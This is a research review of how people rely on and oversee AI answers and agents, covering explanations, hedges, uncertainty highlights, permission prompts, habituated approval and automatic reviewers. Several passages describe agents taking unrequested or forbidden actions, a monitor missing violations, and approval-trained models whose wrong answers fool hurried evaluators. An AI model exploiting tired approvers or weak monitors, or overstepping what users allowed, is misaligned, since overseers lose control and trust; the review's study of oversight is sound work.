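*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested how explanations and sources affect people's reliance on AI answers. In the study, 308 people received hard factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an AI's answer, which was right half the time and appeared alone, with an explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both.

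| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people accepted wrong ones more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding explanations made people accept more of both right and wrong answers. Adding sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

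Sources would probably reduce acceptance of agents' wrong plans by less than the 10 points found for sources without an explanation. A plan nearly always comes with some explanation, and adding sources to an explanation lowered acceptance of wrong answers by only 6 points, from 82.8% to 76.9%.

Sources also can't help much if people don't open them, and 189 of the 308 participants never did. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source still gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but didn't open them. Those who opened one may have been more careful to begin with.

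All the sources in the experiment were real and relevant, and they tended to be accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that fake or useless sources might do harm by making an answer look better supported than it is. Sources can also settle only some kinds of claim. In the plan for the claims web page, a link to the manual lets the engineer check the limit of 50 requests a second. But the company has to decide whether customers should see the status "suspected fraud", so she can't check that part of the plan by following a link.

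Users can catch some errors without checking a source. Three of the AI's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil answered "yes" and then gave populations of about 213 million for the country and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil at roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with such contradictions and 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. The researchers hadn't planned the contradictions, and three questions are too few to rule out other differences. Still, software that highlights two conflicting numbers in a plan would let users judge them without leaving the page.

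### Putting doubt into words

An agent can also state how sure it is instead of pointing to evidence, and people respond strongly to the wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% with "I am sure it's".

That response helps people only if they doubt the answers that are wrong. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people in four groups answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three of the groups had help from an AI search engine that was right half the time. For the first group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". The second group saw impersonal hedges such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems", and the third saw no hedges.

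| Group | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges cut agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and helped people reject its wrong answers. But on the questions the AI got wrong, people with no AI did far better than any group that had one, so the hedges removed only part of the harm.

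The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. In the group with impersonal hedges, a hedge raised people's accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 12 when the AI was right. These effects roughly cancelled out because the AI was right half the time. If the same effects held for an AI that is right 90% of the time, hedging an answer at random would lower accuracy by about 9 points on average (0.9 × 11.7 − 0.1 × 15.2). For a fairly reliable agent, badly placed hedges could therefore be worse than no hedges.

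*I'm Not Sure, But…* also shows why researchers shouldn't simply ask people whether they checked. Participants said they had used their own reading of the linked sources for 64–72% of answers, but they clicked a link for only 31–35%. Some may have counted reading a link's title as reading the source. One participant assumed the AI was right if the title gave the same answer.

More recent work gives no reason to expect much from stated confidence alone. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where people answered questions together with AI partners, the AI's confidence didn't strongly predict whether people switched answers, and its effect depended substantially on the quality of the AI's explanation. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people followed an AI more when its confidence score was high but made no better decisions. They struggled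 with the same cases as the AI, so knowing it was unsure didn't help them find the answer.

The same could happen with a plan. If the agent marks a drug dose as uncertain, a pharmacist can correct it, but a patient can only worry about it or ignore the mark. The mark would be more useful to the patient if it came with something to do, such as a number to call.

### Highlighting likely errors or improbable words

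An interface can also highlight the doubtful parts of an output. A language model writes one token (a piece of text) at a time and assigns each a probability, so the easiest method is to highlight the tokens with low probability.

A low probability often has nothing to do with an error. In the sentence "Purchase the passes for $300", the model may have given similar probabilities to "purchase" and "buy", a choice that makes no difference to the teacher. If it misread the price on the website, it may have given the wrong number a probability of nearly 100%. The highlight would then mark "Purchase" but not the wrong price.

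*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared token probability with a better signal, the likelihood that a programmer would change the token. Thirty programmers each had up to ten minutes to fix each of three flawed pieces of code from OpenAI's Codex, an early coding model. One piece had no highlights, one had highlights on tokens with low probability, and one had highlights on tokens that a programmer would probably change. To find those, the researchers had asked six other programmers to fix the same code and marked whatever at least four of them had edited. Both methods highlighted about the same amount of code.

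| | No highlights | Low model probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 74% | 35% |
| Other tokens left unchanged | 79% | 81% | 87% |
| Usefulness of the highlights (1–7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Programmers worked significantly faster with likely edits highlighted than with improbable tokens highlighted. The differences in tests passed weren't statistically significant. Highlighting improbable tokens had little effect on what people edited. They left 74% of those tokens alone when they were highlighted and 77% when they weren't. Highlighting likely edits lowered the share left alone from 54% to 35%. One participant said the probability highlights were on "stuff that it had gotten right".

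This is a good argument for marking likely errors, but the experiment shows roughly the best that such marks could do, because the highlights came from people who had already repaired the same code. A tool for new plans would have to predict where the errors are, and would sometimes be wrong.

Good highlights may also lead people to miss errors. When the code they were likely to edit was highlighted, people changed less of the unmarked code, which saves time if the marks are complete but can leave errors unnoticed if they aren't. In one task, deleting a single highlighted zero made the code pass every test the participants could run, although it still failed in a rare case. Three of the nine people with those highlights made this mistake, about the same share as without them, but they submitted their code sooner. With so few people, this is only a hint that they relied too much on the highlights.

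*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a larger experiment on AI answers, found clearer signs of both problems. Marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more, without helping them detect errors. Marking it on the relations in an answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less. They also said they relied more on the AI, including its uncertainty marks, although they didn't agree with it more often. This is close to direct evidence that people let the marks replace their own checking, perhaps because they assumed the unmarked parts had already been vetted.

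These experiments tested answers and short pieces of code. Such marks can fail in more ways on an agent's plan, because a step can be right in itself but wrong because of an earlier one, and it isn't obvious which of the two should be marked. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that agents' statements of confidence are often poorly calibrated and may mislead users. It proposes testing whether people judge better when shown measures of the agent's reliability instead, such as its consistency.

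For the aquarium task, the software could run the agent ten times and report that six runs found a saving of $140 and four found $100. The family would learn more from that than from "I'm fairly confident". But if the agent made the same wrong guess about the child's price in all ten runs, the runs would agree on the wrong saving, and the display would present that agreement as a strength.

### What people question in real conversations

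Participants in experiments know they are being studied, and this seems to change how often they check sources. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that people opened sources for 64% of answers when they thought aloud in a supervised session, but 26% in the online experiment. Records of ordinary use avoid this problem. Biswas and Lin examined 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message, from conversations users shared publicly or agreed to give to researchers.

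In about three quarters of these pairs, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of those replies and carried on without doing so in the rest. A language model labeled the replies. One human reviewer looked at a sample of those labeled as checks or challenges and agreed with about nine in ten of the labels, but nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model missed.

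The answers often sounded well sourced without giving a source. Phrases that invoke research, reports or experts appeared in 31.9% of the answers, and written web addresses appeared in 1.33%. The software that detected these phrases was right only about two thirds of the time in a small test. Correcting for that would lower the 31.9% to roughly 21%, still about 16 times the figure for web addresses. The saved records may also be missing some links that users saw on the screen. Even so, phrases such as "according to the official guidelines" seem to be much more common than links, and an agent can easily put the same phrases into a plan.

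Scrutiny also varied widely. In the most skeptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users checked or challenged the AI's responses at least 71% of the time. These conversations were most common when people had asked for technical help (14.0%) or information (12.4%), and least common for writing (5.2%). Users often see technical advice fail, which probably explains part of the difference. They can't see an agent's plan fail before it runs.

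Uncertain wording made only a small difference. After adjusting for the topic, the model and other factors, Biswas and Lin found that users were about 10% more likely to check an answer with such wording, relative to accepting it, and 4% more likely to challenge it. In technical conversations, users checked these answers more but challenged them less. Users also questioned answers with web addresses more often than answers without them. This doesn't mean that links cause doubt, since users who were already skeptical may have asked for them.

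The transcripts don't show whether an answer was right, so a high rate of challenges could reflect careful users or bad answers. They also don't show checks made outside the chat, a limitation shared by Anthropic's analysis of Claude conversations, so a user who confirms every price and then writes "Great, book it" looks the same as one who read nothing. People who stopped replying aren't in the data, whether they left satisfied or gave up on the chatbot.

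## Approval steps and designs that require effort

Before approving, editing or rejecting a plan, the user decides, often without noticing, how carefully to check it. Checking takes time and most plans may be fine, so approving one after a glance is sometimes reasonable.

### When checking pays

On average, checking pays if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the plan has a flaw, d is the chance that the user finds it by checking, L is the loss she avoids by finding it, and c is the cost of the check.

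Suppose an agent wants to book the employee a shuttle to work. One in five of its plans has a flaw, she loses an hour to each flaw she misses, and a proper check takes six minutes. If she finds 65% of flaws, checking saves her an average of 0.2 × 0.65 × 60 = 7.8 minutes, which is more time than the check takes. If the display hides more and she finds only 39%, the saving falls to 4.7 minutes and no longer makes up for the six minutes spent checking. The table adds three other cases. All the figures are illustrative.

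| Situation | p | d | L (min) | c (min) | Expected saving (min) | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display that exposes most flaws | 0.2 | 0.65 | 60 | 6 | 7.8 | Yes |
| Display that hides most flaws | 0.2 | 0.39 | 60 | 6 | 4.7 | No |
| Quick glance | 0.2 | 0.15 | 60 | 0.5 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Reliable agent, same loss | 0.02 | 0.65 | 60 | 6 | 0.8 | No |
| Reliable agent, a week's work at risk | 0.02 | 0.65 | 2,400 | 6 | 31.2 | Yes |

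After subtracting the time each check takes, the glance saves her 1.3 minutes and the thorough check saves 1.8, so a user who skims isn't necessarily careless. The last row supports careful approval of actions that are expensive or hard to undo, even when the agent is rarely wrong.

The values 0.65 and 0.39 match the results for the requirements list and the flowchart, respectively, in the second Magentic-UI study. But participants took more than six minutes per result, and at their speeds neither check would be worth doing to avoid losing an hour.

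The formula also leaves out false alarms. If the employee wrongly questions one sound plan in ten and wastes ten minutes each time, she loses another 0.8 minutes per plan on average. She also has to guess p and d, and she may ignore losses to other people.

In a long task, the timing of the check matters too. If an agent goes wrong at step 3 of 30 and the user looks only at the end, the agent may have to redo nearly everything. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model that schedules checks to minimize the expected time to a correct result, including the time to find an error, correct it and redo the work. They had 48 people supervise agents both with intermediate checks and with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. These results don't show whether people overlooked fewer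 errors.

### Why approval becomes routine

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, each of which covers a single action such as running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show over-reliance, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 3% were dangerous. Anthropic acknowledges that most approval prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but suspects that many users approve by reflex.

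A better test is to plant a dangerous command and see who stops it. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers, replacing the text of one permission prompt partway through each session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

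The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop over a session, because people who click quickly get through more prompts. Anthropic published the results to justify making automatic review the default in its product. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands the company describes as clearly dangerous.

Users seem to treat plans differently. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. This is far from the near-universal trust in He and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because Claude Code users are working on their own code. But users can reject a sound plan because they want something else, and Anthropic doesn't say how many flawed plans users approved.

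Some approval prompts don't give users enough information to check the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run "python3 setup.py" permits whatever code the script contains. In the formula, d is then close to zero, so the user gains almost nothing by reading the prompt.

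Knowing about the risks of agents doesn't seem to make users review actions much more closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 201 developers, 73% of whom knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. These developers were more likely than the others to report approving actions without close review, even after adjusting for how much they used agents (odds ratio 2.76, interval 1.32 to 5.78). Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Software that uses past approvals to decide when to stop asking could therefore count approvals given out of tiredness as signs of trust.

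*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a slower change in field data on code review. It followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines fell from an average of 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient overall.

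Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust does, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But reviewers would also comment less if the code got better. All four of the main agents received updates during 2025, and the researchers did not measure code quality directly, so the data fit both explanations.

### Errors that rarely appear

If agents improve, users will see fewer flawed plans, and people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of searches contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

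A better agent can leave fewer errors undetected overall, even though people are more likely to miss each error it makes. In 1,000 searches at those rates, people would miss 35 of 500 common targets but only 3 of 10 rare ones.

One explanation is that people stop looking sooner when they expect to find nothing. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead attribute most misses to drifting attention, based on 60 people who searched for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time. Professionals miss targets too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

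*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several obvious remedies that have failed: forcing a delay before answering, showing half the items at a time, and using an eye tracker to point out areas the person hasn't looked at. The failure of forced delays suggests that simply disabling the "approve" button for ten seconds may not work either.

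Planting extra targets worked better. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. In one condition, they mixed in 50 more displays that each contained a T, and showed students where it was after they answered. In another, they put 50 extra displays, half of them with a T, in the middle of the task. Students found more of the real targets with either method, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Later experiments suggested that the extra targets helped by making targets seem more common, and that they had to resemble the real ones to work.

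An agent's software could do something similar by occasionally showing a plan with a planted error, blocking the plan from running, and then revealing the error. But if most planted errors were wrong dates, the user might get better at spotting those and no better at noticing a missing step. A letter is also much easier to recognize than an unsuitable plan, so this approach would need its own test.

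### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts quick, habitual judgment when someone is making a decision. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at a photo of a meal, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

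In the forcing designs, people had to click a button to see the AI's advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer on their own first and then revise. In the ordinary designs, the advice and an explanation appeared immediately.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
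| Followed the AI's wrong advice on the ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1–5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| "The system was complex" (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those questions. The three designs didn't differ significantly from each other.

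Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that forcing also made people reject some good advice. When the AI was right, people's accuracy was roughly 72% with the ordinary designs and 67% with the forcing designs, as estimated from the averages. If those rates held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by two or three points. Forcing makes most sense where accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than questioning a right one.

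In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, people found the forcing designs, which reduced over-reliance most, significantly more complex. The differences in trust and in willingness to use them could be due to chance, so the averages only partly support the paper's claim that these designs received the least favorable ratings. People who trusted or liked a system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a satisfaction survey could lead a company to drop the safer design.

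The researchers also tested whether people who enjoy demanding mental work gained more, and the result depended heavily on which part of the task they measured. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, only those people improved significantly when the AI was wrong (from 2% to 11%, against 3% to 6% for the rest). But both groups improved at identifying the ingredient, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26% respectively.

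Ghosh and colleagues tried using forcing questions with agents' plans, which is closer to an approval step, but their analyses conflict, so it is unclear whether the questions helped.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

One of Buçinca and colleagues' designs had people commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) tested this step separately and found that it increased over-reliance.

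In one online study, 298 people judged whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. The AI was wrong about four of the students. Half of the participants saw its prediction immediately, and the others made their own prediction first. Within each half, some also saw an explanation. Those who predicted first were significantly more likely to end up agreeing with the AI when it was wrong, whether or not they saw an explanation.

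The two experiments may disagree because their tasks differ. In the meal study, the AI's mistakes came from failing to recognize an ingredient that people could see in the photo. In the dropout study, participants had a table of grades and debts, which doesn't show whether a student will drop out. Those who decided first were right 67% of the time before they saw the AI's prediction, and they may have treated the AI as a second opinion when they were unsure. Buçinca and colleagues' results also combine deciding first with two other designs, so the studies don't test exactly the same thing.

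Earlier results are similarly mixed. Spillner and colleagues cite one study in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often if they had judged the image first, and another in which people performed better when they decided first. If the AI performs better than they do, people can improve simply by agreeing with it more often.

The study also found that participants' trust ratings correlated only weakly (0.25) with how often they agreed with the AI. Deciding first increased over-reliance but had no overall effect on trust, so trust ratings alone would not have revealed this harm.

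If users had to decide before seeing an agent's plan, they would have to write their own, which defeats much of the purpose of having an agent. A lighter version would ask the employee to enter her pick-up point before she sees the shuttle plan. She or the software could then compare it with the address in step 2. This would work only for requirements she knows in advance, and none of these experiments tested it.

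### Fewer approvals, better placed

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that present agent design weakens the oversight it depends on. An overseer needs attention, an understanding of what the agent is doing, and skill at the underlying task. Repeated prompts wear down her attention, and handing over the work deprives her of practice, so she is least prepared in the rare cases when her oversight matters most. If developers also treat her hurried approvals as signs of success, training may favor confident, easily skimmed plans that are even harder to scrutinize.

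The support for this argument comes from research in many fields rather than a single test of the whole chain. Some of the evidence on mental effort comes from studies of essay writing. The last step is plausible because, in Wen and colleagues' experiments, training models on approval made their wrong answers more convincing to hurried evaluators. But Mitchell and colleagues call the full cycle a potential feedback loop, and nobody has shown it operating in deployed agents.

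Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents differ from search engines, so people may not adapt to them in the same way. A search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize as it works. Better explanations and logs help, they say, but may not solve the problem because a tired person may not read them.

The paper suggests asking reviewers questions such as "What assumption does this approval rest on?" at important moments. It also suggests reserving approval for decisions that need human judgment, grouping related actions into one review, and leaving routine checks to software. Organizations could add breaks, rotate staff, and plant known errors, although the paper warns that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance.

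Some agents already limit when they ask for approval. Mozannar and colleagues describe how Magentic-UI is instructed to ask before sending an email or making a purchase, but not before an ordinary web search. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit project files without review because the user can inspect the changes later, and sends riskier actions to an automatic reviewer. In an early test on 52 real cases of agents overstepping, that reviewer missed 17%. Anthropic says it shouldn't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

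*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the closest test of fewer approvals. In a simulated day, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through, and participants decided on the other ten. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

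| | Every action | Actions a model selected | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Showing people fewer prompts saved a little time but didn't make them more selective. With the model's help, seven of every ten prompts concerned an unrequested action, compared with seven of eighteen without it. People still blocked no more of these actions, and the small difference between the two groups could be chance. Setting rules didn't help either, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved most of the actions they were asked about.

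Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit over a full working day. Some approvals may not have been mistakes. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had requested but many travelers would welcome.

The content of an approval prompt may matter as much as its frequency. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine unless the user knows what is in the file.

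They had 80 people make 960 decisions about such requests, half of them unsafe, using four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

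Most of the improvement came from adding information. Stating the combined effect may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but the adjusted interval for the difference compared with the log runs from 20 percentage points fewer to 4 points more. Both fuller prompts were also much more demanding than the short description.

The extra effort can still be worthwhile. The last prompt took about 17 seconds longer than the short description and prevented 31 more unsafe approvals per 100 unsafe requests. If one request in a hundred is unsafe, the added time is justified when an unsafe approval is worse than losing about an hour and a half, ignoring the extra safe requests that people refused. Leaking a client's invoices would easily be that harmful, but giving a draft a bad name wouldn't be.

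In the experiment, the statements about combined effects were always correct. In real use, software would have to work them out. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89% of 120 violations. If the monitor missed the raw rows in the invoice file, the prompt would not warn the user, and someone used to relying on the prompt's summary might not open the log.
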